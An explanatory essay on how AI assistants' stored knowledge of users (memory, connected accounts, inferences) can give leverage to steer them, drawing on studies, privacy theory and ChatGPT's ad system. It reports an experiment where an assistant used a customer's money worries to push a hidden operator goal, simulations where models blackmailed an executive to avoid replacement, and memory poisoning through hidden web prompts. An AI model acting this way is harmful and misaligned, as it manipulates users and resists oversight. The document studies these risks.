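# Information leverage: how AI assistants' knowledge of their users can be used to steer them

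## What an assistant knows about its user, and what counts as leverage

AI assistants are conversational systems that advise people or carry out tasks for them, and many now hold facts about their users, such as their debts, illnesses, moods and plans. Information leverage is the added ability to steer a person that comes from knowing such facts. In an experiment by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), described in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, an airline customer asked the airline's assistant whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentioned that money was extremely tight. The assistant recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason. The researchers had told the model to promote the voucher, in instructions that a real customer would not see. Without those instructions, the same model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts.

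If anything, a customer short of money has more reason than most to want the larger sum in cash. The remark about money supported the refund, but the assistant used it to argue for the voucher.

An exchange like this one involves three parties. A developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model. An operator, here the airline, deploys it and writes its standing instructions, called the system prompt. The user sees only the conversation. In consumer products such as ChatGPT, the developer and the operator are the same company.

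### Five routes to a profile

The airline customer volunteered the decisive fact, and this kind of self-disclosure is the simplest way for an assistant to learn about someone. People have ordinary reasons to do it. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide to how these systems adapt to their users, Sampson and Bogen (2025) point out that someone who names their neighbourhood gets better restaurant tips, and that users may go to a chatbot specifically for support with their health or state of mind. Disclosure is the whole purpose of those support conversations.

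Memory carries what a user has disclosed from one conversation into later ones. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a reprint of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article, describes the case of Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah. He told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule, and again when he complained about a bad day at work. He ended up using different chatbots for different parts of his life. A doctor, an employer and a sister each know a different part of a person, and few people know all of it. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, thinks general-purpose assistants wear away this division, which Del Rosario restored by hand.

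Connected accounts give an assistant facts that the user never typed into a chat. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president for the Gemini app, describes standing in a tyre shop without knowing his tyre size. Gemini suggested one set of tyres for daily driving and another for all weathers, and for the second it referred to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in his photos. It also read his licence plate from a picture and used his email to identify the exact version of his van.

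An assistant can also infer things its user never stated. A request usually implies something about the person making it, and a system can record that implication as a fact. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of what ChatGPT had stored about its users, reports that when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." When another asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, it noted that he wanted to improve his energy by changing his diet. A system can make bolder guesses from a person's whole history of text. Ireri describes an experiment on the discussion site Reddit in which University of Zurich researchers had a language model infer people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their past posts.

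Such guesses can be wrong. Woodward concedes that hundreds of photos from a golf course may lead Gemini to conclude that a man loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. The Wall Street Journal article gives the example of a parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and weeks later gets productivity advice that assumes the parent has an attention disorder. A mistaken profile can still steer a person, though perhaps less reliably than an accurate one.

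The last way an assistant can learn about its user is through the operator. A shop already has its customers' purchase histories, and a bank has its customers' transactions. Sampson and Bogen describe how a business can connect such records to an assistant, which looks them up as needed. An airline's assistant could have a customer's past bookings and complaints before the customer writes anything. The business can provide account settings such as age, sex and location in the same way.

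### How a stored fact reaches an answer

An assistant's model does not ordinarily change as a user talks to it. The same model serves everyone, and facts about each person are stored in files outside it, which Ireri calls non-parametric memory. According to Sampson and Bogen, developers could conceivably fine-tune a model on one person's data, but they mostly fine-tune for whole fields or groups of users. So a remark made in March has to pass through several pieces of software before it can affect an answer in May.

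Suppose a user planning a holiday mentions that they are stressed about money. The system first uses a model to extract details from the conversation that may be useful later, such as this one. In the version of ChatGPT that Dash and colleagues examined, the model did this during the conversation by sending a short sentence about the user to a tool named "bio", which saved it to the user's account.

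Some systems retrieve what they have stored about a user by adding a standing summary to every new conversation. Others search the stored entries for those closest in meaning to the user's new question. They convert each entry and the question into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and select the nearest matches. A question about changing jobs can therefore bring up a note about money even though the two share no words.

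The software then places the retrieved notes in the text that the model reads before it replies, along with the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The model composes its answer from all of this text. Jiang and colleagues note that developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages. If the system prompt contains an instruction to sell a loan, that instruction is now a few lines from the note about money worries, and the model can use the note to sell the loan without any further step.

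A stored note about a user can affect a chatbot's advice even without a sales goal. In a hypothetical case from the Hindustan Times reprint, a user asks for career advice, and a chatbot with a stored note about the user's money stress steers them towards better-paid jobs and away from ones that would suit them better. The user cannot tell why the advice seems off, because the chatbot does not mention the note. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in the same article that memory "definitely steers" results, but that nobody really knows by how much.

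Two things make it harder to trace how stored information reaches an answer. First, some systems use other AI models to analyse a person's behaviour and compress the result into a long string of numbers, and Sampson and Bogen warn that it is then difficult to say which characteristics the numbers capture. Second, outsiders can add entries to an assistant's memory. Microsoft security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. They found more than fifty such prompts from 31 companies, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). Such an entry holds no information about the user, but it is stored with the entries that do and reaches later answers in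 the same way.

### What ChatGPT had stored about 65 people

Companies do not publish what their assistants have saved about people, so outsiders have had little evidence to study. Dash and colleagues got access through the GDPR, the EU data-protection law that gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and each user requested and donated their own history. Of these histories, 65 contained memory entries. The 2,050 entries came from 1,058 conversations, in which about one user message in eleven led ChatGPT to save something.

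The most widely repeated finding is that ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without being asked. The researchers searched the message before each new entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory", and found one in 84 cases, or 4%. This method misses requests worded differently. The phrases they list are also all in English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requested memories may well be higher, but it would have to be many times higher before requests accounted for most of the entries.

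Just over half the entries (52%) had psychological content, which the researchers sorted using a scheme from research on how people understand one another's minds. Some of it is intimate. One entry recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure, particularly in big career decisions. A third recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. From that entry, a seller of health products could learn what the user needs, what limits their options, and that they tend to trust ChatGPT.

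Much of the 52% is milder than these examples. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries fell under "desires", which includes preferences as well as hopes and goals. Fleeting states were rarer, and emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries. The researchers observe that ChatGPT mostly kept lasting aims and attitudes. To someone who wanted to steer a user, a lasting aim would be useful for longer than a passing mood.

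The third figure, 28%, is the share of entries containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and names account for a good part of it. The legal category for sensitive data, which includes health, religion and ethnicity, covered 7% of entries, though Columbia Journalism Review described the full 28% as sensitive. Even so, 54% of participants had at least one entry in the sensitive category, and 35% had one about health, although OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked. The labels came from a language model, GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on personal data and 93% of the time on psychological content, so the 52% figure is more reliable than the 28%.

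Most entries were faithful to what people had written. When GPT-4o compared each one with the user's full history, it rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have. Most of the stored profile is therefore information that users disclosed themselves, and inferences like the Nirvana one are a minority.

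To study what ChatGPT had not saved, Dash and colleagues had smaller open models imitate its extraction step on people's other messages. Between 32% and 35% of the notes these models produced contained personal data, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's own notes. Much of the disclosure was also unnecessary. The researchers had the models reword messages so that they no longer described the sender. For example, a user's statement that they badly need to stop smoking cannabis becomes a general question about strategies for stopping. In a sample of 36 messages, human raters found the answers to the reworded versions as useful as the answers to the originals in about nine cases out of ten.

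The group was small, nearly three-quarters male, and mostly from the United States and Europe. ChatGPT's memory has also changed since the study, which covered "saved memories", a written list that OpenAI launched in 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new system, says the old one relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. That is hard to reconcile with the 4% in the donated histories. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes a picture of the user from many past chats. In 2026 it rebuilt memory around that process. Explicit requests matter even less in the new design, but no comparable study has counted what it holds.

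### What the main assistants can draw on now

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, by late October 2026 the assistant could use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, with some variation by plan and region. OpenAI tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear beneath a personalised answer. However, the summary may omit details, and the list may not show every factor that shaped a response. Users can therefore find evidence that a private fact influenced a recommendation, but they can't rule it out if they find none.

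Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual accounts with its assistant, Claude, which saves topics during a conversation without being asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* sets stricter limits on content than OpenAI's page does. Claude does not store topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity unless the user opts in, and it never stores criminal history, immigration status, or government ID and financial account numbers. Claude is also designed to exclude from memory any chat that has used a person's linked financial accounts. Neither list names money worries like the airline customer's, although the opt-in list also covers "other similar areas".

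Google's assistant has the widest reach into accounts, and that reach has grown within the year. Woodward's launch in January 2026 covered paying subscribers in the United States, with connections off by default. Google then opened the feature to free users in the United States (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*). In March Google listed four groups of connectable services: Workspace (which includes mail, calendar and documents), Photos, Search and YouTube. By November it had added contacts and Google Wallet. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* mentions payment methods, information from linked financial accounts, and "insights" about the user, their relationships and the people in their world. Google warns there that the data may touch on race, religion or health. Woodward says Gemini tries not to make assumptions about these subjects unless the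 user raises them.

Gemini also keeps a memory of its conversations, with a summary that the user can read and correct. Google currently offers this only to adults in the United States with a paid AI plan, according to OKdiario's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA*, which cites the company's help pages. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* found the summary detailed and largely accurate, despite never having written a biography for the chatbot. But it confused some of the reviewer's real interests with things the reviewer had only been trying out on Gemini.

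Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's assistant also have memory, and profiles have begun to move between companies. When Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March 2026, it also made it easier to import histories from rival chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Deleting a profile is harder. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, so the user has to delete it separately. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that when Bogen tested such controls in July 2025, the systems sometimes deleted a memory on request and sometimes restored deleted ones.

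### Leverage, and the kinds of influence it can serve

"Information leverage" is a working label, as the literature has no settled term. Jiang and colleagues use a narrower term, "vulnerability-targeted manipulation", which requires both a hidden goal from the operator and a vulnerability that the customer has disclosed. Information leverage can also rest on a fact that nobody would call a weakness, or on one that came from a mailbox rather than from the customer's own disclosure. It also exists where nobody has set a goal, as in the career advice example.

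The word "added" in the definition implies a comparison. The leverage a fact confers is the difference between how far an assistant can move a person's choice when it knows the fact and how far the same assistant, with the same aim, could move that person's choice without it. Even a very private fact gives no leverage if it makes no such difference. Leverage is only an ability, and the user may gain from it. For example, an honest adviser who knows that money is tight can explain the case for the refund in the terms that matter most to the customer.

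The kind of influence separates good uses from bad ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion broadly as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, with deception as a special case of manipulation. The study treats nudging and coercion separately. The table follows these distinctions, using hypothetical examples that each start from the customer's remark that money is tight.

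| Kind of influence | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offering facts and reasons that the person can weigh, with the goal in the open | The assistant points out that the refund is worth $270 more, which counts for a lot when money is tight. |
| Nudging | Changing how the options appear while leaving all of them open | Because the customer is short of cash, the assistant shows an "instant" voucher first and puts the refund behind a link. |
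| Manipulation | Getting round the person's reasoning, often without their noticing | The assistant plays on the worry: with things so tight, why not take the voucher now and have one problem fewer? |
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | The assistant claims that a refund takes three months, too long for someone short of money, when it takes a week. |
| Coercion | Threatening the person or removing their acceptable options | The assistant warns that the airline will cancel a return flight the customer cannot afford to replace unless they take the voucher. |

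Real replies are harder to classify. The recommendation in the airline experiment had the form of a reason, and on its face it was neither a lie nor a threat, because it cited a true fact and left the refund available. But that fact favours the refund, so the advice works only on a customer who does not think it through, which makes it manipulation. An assistant that passes for a neutral adviser while following a sales instruction arguably also creates a false belief about itself.

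Nudging is harder to distinguish from manipulation in a conversation than on a web page. A designer can nudge a page's users by rearranging buttons or changing defaults. In a chat, the user sees little besides the reply, so the assistant nudges through what it mentions first, dwells on or leaves out, and the user has no other version to compare the reply with.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms of manipulation. The process itself is harmful because it fails to respect a person's capacity to deliberate, and on their account this is true even when the attempt fails. The outcome may also be harmful, if the person changes their mind and is worse off for it. A customer who saw through the pitch and took the $420 would have suffered only the first harm.

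Information leverage means steering someone without threats, so it excludes coercion, even coercion that uses personal information. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, some models with access to a fictional company's email tried to blackmail an executive by threatening to expose his affair unless he called off their replacement. The executive in that scenario knows that he is under pressure and from whom, whereas the airline customer had no such warning.

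## The view that access to personal information is itself power over a person

The airline's assistant steered its customer because researchers had told it to promote vouchers. Many privacy scholars and campaigners think the problem began earlier, when the customer mentioned money and the system could use that fact. In their view, the instruction only used a power that already existed, and an operator with better intentions would have held the same power.

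According to this argument, detailed knowledge of a person shows where their judgement is weak, and a medium that adapts to each user can exploit that weakness one person at a time. That person cannot see what other people see, so they cannot notice the difference and object to it. Their autonomy therefore suffers even when nothing bad comes of it. Legal scholars and philosophers worked out most of this argument between 2014 and 2019, with targeted advertising and phone apps in mind.

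### From a weak point to a tailored pitch

In 1999 the law professors Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for firms' exploitation of their customers' mental limits. For example, a shop charges $9.99 because buyers perceive the price as closer to $9 than to $10. That trick works on buyers in general and earns a little from each. Calo (2014) built on this idea in *Digital Market Manipulation*, arguing that a firm with enough data could find the weak points of a single buyer.

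Behavioural researchers found the several dozen known biases slowly, by guessing at each one and testing it in an experiment. A firm with millions of transaction records can instead look for occasions when customers behaved unexpectedly and to its advantage, record the circumstances, and wait for them to recur. The firm doesn't need to know why customers behaved that way. In Calo's invented example, a jeweller could profit from the discovery that people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut.

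The firm can then fit the pitch to the person. Calo cites research on "persuasion profiling", in which software learns what kind of appeal moves each consumer. A firm can then describe a toothpaste as "best selling" to someone who follows the crowd and as available "while supplies last" to someone who fears scarcity. Good salespeople have always done something similar, but they serve one customer at a time and cannot redesign the shop for each one. Mass advertising reaches millions of people with much the same message. Calo thought that combining personal tailoring with mass reach was new, and called it "the systemization of the personal". He admitted that he was speculating to a degree. The early signs he cited included a patent application for advertising designed with behavioural economics, and a trade in "sucker lists" of people whom analysts had classed as vulnerable.

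In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung described what she called the "hypernudge", a set of choices that software keeps rearranging for one person, based on that person's behaviour and on patterns across the whole population of users. An ordinary nudge, such as a cafeteria putting fruit at eye level, is the same for everyone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum adopt Yeung's term in *Online Manipulation* (2019) and point out that such a system may find dispositions that people cannot see in themselves. Withholding information gives a user only partial protection, because the system can infer what is missing from data about similar people.

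These works largely assume that tailored influence is effective, an assumption that needs experimental testing. Cambridge Analytica, a political services firm, claimed to have built psychological profiles of about 220 million American voters. Susser and colleagues write that it "seems incontrovertible" that the firm's efforts worked at some level, and later that the extent of their effect remains a mystery.

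### Why a good outcome does not settle the matter

Susser and colleagues add an argument about autonomy. They define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision, and they think digital technology suits it because people look through a screen without noticing it, much as they do with spectacles. Someone reading a news feed thinks about the news, and seldom about why an item appeared when it did. Calo describes a consumer who has a vague suspicion about how companies treat her. She does not know whether other people pay the same price, or whether announcing a parent's death online will later bring her advertisements about fathers and sons, so she can hardly contest either practice.

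Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation can wrong a person even when the result is good. They imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight, and agrees that an evening of drinking would be a mistake. The person's friends know this, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person reads the articles and does not drink. The friends told no lies and the outcome is the one the person wanted, but on this account it is still manipulation, because the friends covertly supplied the motive the person acted on, and the person would feel manipulated on finding out. Hidden steering interferes with both parts of autonomy, which are the ability to deliberate competently and the ability to endorse the resulting decision as one's own.

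Calo would not go so far. He wants regulators and courts to intervene only where the interests of firm and consumer clearly diverge, as when a firm charges a customer more for flowers because it knows she just fought with her spouse. Susser and colleagues reply that a conflict of interest is not the main problem. By their reasoning, an assistant that secretly played on the airline customer's money worries to secure the $420 refund would also have wronged the customer. The martini case shows that people can manipulate a friend to the friend's own benefit, but it does not show that this is a serious wrong, and most people would probably soon forgive these friends.

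### What conversation changes

Trackers had to guess at people's weak points from clicks and purchases, whereas people describe theirs to an assistant in full sentences. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that conversation encourages oversharing because a simple chat box makes it easy to forget to remove names, account numbers and emotional detail. It says the resulting portrait is richer than any search history and includes moods, medical goals and half-finished love letters. The essay cites a study of 300 tools in which more than 4% of prompts and 20% of files contained confidential information. It gives no matching figure for search engines, so the comparison is plausible but not demonstrated.

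Trust may lead users to disclose even more. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to privacy when people use an assistant in ways that resemble a relationship. People tend to become more trusting and more comfortable sharing as they get used to a system, and they tend to share something personal in return when it does so first. Register, Khan and colleagues cite a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which users' sense that the bot was humanlike and authentic encouraged mutual disclosure. Calo had earlier described a simpler version, in experiments where a computer mentioned the year it was made before asking for the user's date of birth. He called it "disclosure ratcheting" when such methods are used to draw out information that then helps to draw out more. Some users also grow so tired of managing their privacy that they stop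 trying.

However, chatbots and social robots make some people uncomfortable, which can lead them to say less. Register and colleagues therefore call current predictions tentative. Still, Dash and colleagues found notes on loneliness and fear of failure in ChatGPT's memory, which suggests that many people overcome any discomfort.

An AI assistant can also collect personal information and use it to influence the person in the same conversation. An advertising network has to reach the person somewhere else, often in a space they can recognise as advertising, whereas an assistant that learns of a worry writes the next piece of advice itself. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes an invented user, Layla, who has signed up for a boxing class. Her assistant tells her that she needs equipment by Monday and offers a few choices that fit her budget for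 the month. Layla wonders whether the products are good or merely advertised, and tries to remember whether she ever let the assistant see her budget, but time is short and the reviews look positive, so she buys the equipment.

Layla can't tell whether the advice was honest, since an honest adviser might well have offered her the same gloves. Privacy International thinks she has reason to be suspicious, because Google and Meta make their money from advertising and Amazon makes money from placement in its marketplace. Competition law can require the big firms to give their rivals equal access to people's data and devices, but the group asks whether any company should have privileged access at all.

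### A health worry in a shopping answer

Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote *Online Manipulation*, had earlier developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which helps explain what may be wrong in cases like Layla's. It holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but would object if the doctor passed them to a stranger. In Register and colleagues' account of the theory, describing a flow means identifying the person the information is about, its sender, its receiver, the type of information, and the rule that governs its transmission.

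*When your AI knows you better than anyone* gives the example of a user typing, "I woke up anxious about my cardiology appointment." Suppose the assistant stores this, and a month later the user asks which watch to buy. The assistant recommends an expensive model with a heart monitor, for peace of mind.

| Element | The question about the appointment | The question about the watch |
|---|---|---|
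| Person concerned | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The assistant's memory |
| Receiver | The assistant, as a source of health advice | The assistant, as a shopping adviser, and perhaps a seller behind it |
| Type of information | Anxiety about a heart appointment | The same anxiety |
| Rule | The user shares it to get help with the appointment | The software retrieves whatever seems relevant |

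Under contextual integrity, both the receiver of the information and the rule governing it have changed. The same software runs both conversations, but Register and colleagues hold that an actor's role in a setting helps determine what kind of actor it is, and a shopping adviser has a different role from a health adviser. Someone who thinks of privacy as data security would see no problem, because the information may never have left the company's servers.

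After finding that a new flow of information breaks a norm, Nissenbaum considers how it affects the purposes of the setting and the interests of the individual and society. If the user had asked for a marathon training plan, a reminder about the cardiologist would have served the purpose for which they shared the worry. The watch recommendation may mainly serve the seller, and a user who sees where it came from may not mention their next symptom. Assessors can therefore use the method to distinguish welcome uses of a memory from unwelcome ones without first establishing anyone's motive.

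The theory has more trouble with settings without established norms. Doctors and teachers work in institutions with long-standing expectations about information, whereas a general-purpose assistant handles a heart appointment and a shopping list in the same window. A critic can apply the clinic's norms to anything medical, and a company can answer that users expect an assistant to remember what they told it. The theory alone does not determine which of them is right.

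### Whether manipulation must be hidden

Several philosophers deny that manipulation has to be secret. In Robert Noggle's influential account, one person manipulates another by pushing their beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, for example by stirring up an emotion that does not fit the situation. Manipulators can do this openly, and Noggle gives the example of Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness. Anne Barnhill's example is a blatant guilt trip, and Moti Gorin's is an employee who openly tries to make a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion.

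Susser and colleagues answer all three by arguing that pressure is coercion if the target cannot resist it, and that a target who can resist but gives in has been persuaded by a bad reason and still makes their own decision. Guilt trips fit neither description well. People who give in to them usually had other acceptable options, so they were not coerced. Calling their guilt a bad reason ignores that someone caused it to stop them from weighing reasons. Under the definition used here, manipulation often goes unnoticed but does not have to, so it can include such cases.

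Another of Privacy International's scenes shows how an assistant might openly apply pressure. The morning after Layla argues with a relative, the assistant asks how she is feeling and offers to order her favourite food. She is surprised and slightly angry because she does not remember letting it listen, but she orders the food anyway, knowing it will comfort her.

An assistant can pressure a user openly while hiding why it chose that form of pressure. Susser and colleagues discuss the notifications that Uber sent to drivers who tried to log off, such as one telling a driver that they were $10 away from making $330. Drivers may feel pressed, but the researchers do not consider the practice manipulative, because the pressure is neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly tied the earnings goal to the driver's upcoming bills. The message could be word for word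 the same, but Uber would be using private information about the driver without the driver's knowledge.

The definition of manipulation affects what would count as a remedy. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling users how an assistant is influencing them ends it. But if Noggle is right, a user could fully understand the pressure and still give in to it.

### Whether unused power wrongs anyone

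A sceptic can argue that there is nothing wrong with an assistant having a profile of its user, at least until someone uses it. Doctors know what their patients fear, and old friends know how to make each other feel guilty, but nobody accuses them of doing wrong merely by knowing these things.

Susser and colleagues offer limited help against this objection. They hold that manipulation requires that someone intends an influence to be hidden and that the influence actually affects a decision. Because effects are hard to prove, they mostly discuss "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A profile that nobody acts on doesn't meet this definition either, because it isn't a strategy.

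The Oxford group comes closer to the claim that unused power already does harm. Register and colleagues understand autonomy as control over important aspects of one's own life, and they argue that people who lose control over access to their information lose some autonomy, even if no one misuses the information. But in the same paper they distinguish between a machine merely acquiring information, which creates only hypothetical risks, and an observer understanding it, which immediately reduces privacy. They leave open whether an AI system could itself be such an observer.

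People can also be harmed by believing that they are being watched. Calo counts the anxiety this belief causes as a privacy harm in its own right, and Register and colleagues worry that people will express themselves less freely around assistants. Both harms can occur without anyone misusing a profile, but they affect only people who suspect they are being observed.

The strongest reply to the sceptic is about dependence. Philosophers in the republican tradition argue that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. A user whose profile is held by a well-behaved company is in a very mild version of that position. Privacy International observes that a company can change what data it processes, and how, with a software update or a new policy. The comparison is strained because users can stop using an assistant, although they may find it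 harder to take their profile with them. The argument gives a good reason to put limits on the company in advance, but it does not show that every user has already suffered an injury.

Societies already limit some people who hold this kind of knowledge. Doctors owe their patients confidentiality. Calo gives the example of estate agents who act for house buyers. These agents know what the buyer can afford, and their commission rises with the price. Some jurisdictions impose a duty of fair dealing on them. The duty applies to all of them, including the honest ones, because it arises from their position and how they are paid.

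## The view that the danger lies in whom the assistant serves

Doctors know far more intimate things about people than an estate agent on commission does, yet most patients accept this because doctors owe them loyalty. Some writers on AI conclude from this contrast that knowledge of a person becomes leverage only when the adviser who holds it has another interest to serve. They therefore consider the conflict of interest the fault to correct, and think how much the adviser knows matters less.

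The airline experiment supports this view, because the assistant favoured the voucher only when the researchers had told it to. The view also explains why people often want an adviser to know more about them. For example, even a loyal doctor is dangerous to a patient whose allergy they don't know about.

Doctors have conflicts of interest too. A surgeon may earn more by operating than by telling a patient to wait. Medicine has developed licensing, professional duties and second opinions to guard against such conflicts, but AI assistants came into use without most of these safeguards.

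### A principal-agent problem with several parties

In economics and law, a principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may want something different and whom the principal cannot fully observe. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give a simple case. You send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills you for $10,000 and keeps the difference. You get the widgets at the price you agreed to and may never learn that they cost less. The law forbids this because agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act only for the principal's benefit. Because of this duty, the principal doesn't have to foresee and forbid every such trick.

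With an AI assistant, more parties have a stake in the advice. The user wants it to be sound. The operator may want a sale, or a cheap end to a complaint. The developer wants revenue and wants the user to come back. If advertising funds the product, advertisers also pay the developer for a chance to sell to the user. These interests often coincide. An airline, for example, gains from satisfied customers. When they diverge, the user is unlikely to notice, because they can't see the system prompt or the options the assistant left out. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, adds that users cannot inspect how a developer trains, tests or revises a system. They can share less or stop using it, but doing so doesn't help them find out whose interests it serves.

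Riedl and Desai apply the widget case to shopping assistants. A user asks for an item under $500, and the assistant finds it at $425 and $450 but buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with that seller. They call this the "agentic loyalty problem" and distinguish it from ordinary error, such as a shopping bot's purchase of a dozen eggs for $31.43, though a buyer might not be able to tell the two apart. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the $450 purchase could arguably pass all three tests, because it meets the request and involves no false statement. Human agents who cheat also risk fines or prison, but software doesn't, so any penalty has to fall on a company.

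An assistant can fail its user even when it has no conflict of interest. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examines agents that deal with others on a user's behalf, for example by negotiating with a vendor. The other side may flatter the agent or invent a deadline to get information out of it. An agent that tends to help whoever it is talking to could reveal the most its user would pay. Removing conflicts of interest would not fix this weakness, because it comes from how developers train the model.

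### Steering with true statements

A disloyal assistant can steer its user without lying. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

Suppose a user wants to borrow $9,000 and has told the assistant that they dread the last week of every month, when their money runs out. They can take a three-year loan at $290 a month, for a total of $10,440, or a five-year loan at $200 a month, for a total of $12,000. The operator earns a commission on the five-year loan.

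| What the assistant decides | A reply that steers | A fuller reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to mention | The monthly payments | The monthly payments and the total costs |
| What comes first | The five-year loan is $90 a month cheaper | The five-year loan costs $1,560 more overall |
| Which of the user's concerns to cite | The dread of the last week of the month | The same dread, set against two more years of debt |

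Everything in the middle column is true. The assistant's knowledge of the user matters most in the last row, where it lets the assistant connect low payments to a fear the user has described, rather than only praise them in general. If another user had said they hated being in debt, and the commission were on the three-year loan, the assistant could lead with the total cost. A profile lets the assistant choose, for each person, the true fact that best serves the seller.

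The five-year loan may still be right for this user, because missed payments on the other loan could cost them more than $1,560. A loyal adviser might therefore send exactly the same reply as an assistant that is steering the user. For this reason, people who hold this view would rather remove the commission than regulate the wording.

Operators can also ask for this kind of disguise. In one version of their experiment, Jiang and colleagues told models to hide their objective and write like a neutral, balanced adviser. One reply read as an even comparison of costs but ended by offering a customer who was short of money a financing plan that committed them to the option the operator preferred.

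### What advertisers can buy in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription at $8 a month. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, to let users turn personalisation off, and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The first advertisements would match the user's current conversation.

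When the test began in the United States on 9 February, the matching drew on more information. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with advertisements. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system may also use memories if the user has turned on both memory and personalised advertisements. With personalisation off, it still uses the current conversation and basic context such as general location. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalising their advertisements. OpenAI's help page does not make clear whether content that memory takes from connected apps, such as Gmail, can be used to select advertisements.

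OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter responses, and that by default ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement the user is looking at. If it keeps these promises, a user's money worries will not lead ChatGPT to recommend an advertiser's loan, but they could still affect which advertisement appears under the answer.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a textbook auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a score for how relevant the advertisement is, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. A removal firm that bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 2 would beat a furniture shop that bids $5 with a score of 1, by 8 to 5, and would pay $2.50 a click. OpenAI does not give its exact formula, but personal information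 would enter such an auction through the score. If the user mentioned in an earlier chat that they were moving house, the removal firm's score would rise. The firm would gain from that remark without seeing it, so OpenAI can keep conversations private from advertisers and still sell them the benefit of what users disclose.

Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for purchases instead of clicks. That favours showing ads when people are most likely to buy, whatever the reason. In her introduction to a guest essay by Miranda Bogen on personalised AI, Helen Toner recalls a story about where this led on social media. Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless or vulnerable and sold that information to advertisers, who could offer beauty products to a teenage girl after she had deleted a selfie.

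OpenAI's advertising rules would exclude some cases of this kind. The company does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or near sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. Its help page does not include money trouble among its examples of sensitive topics, and some financial firms may advertise if they meet stricter criteria.

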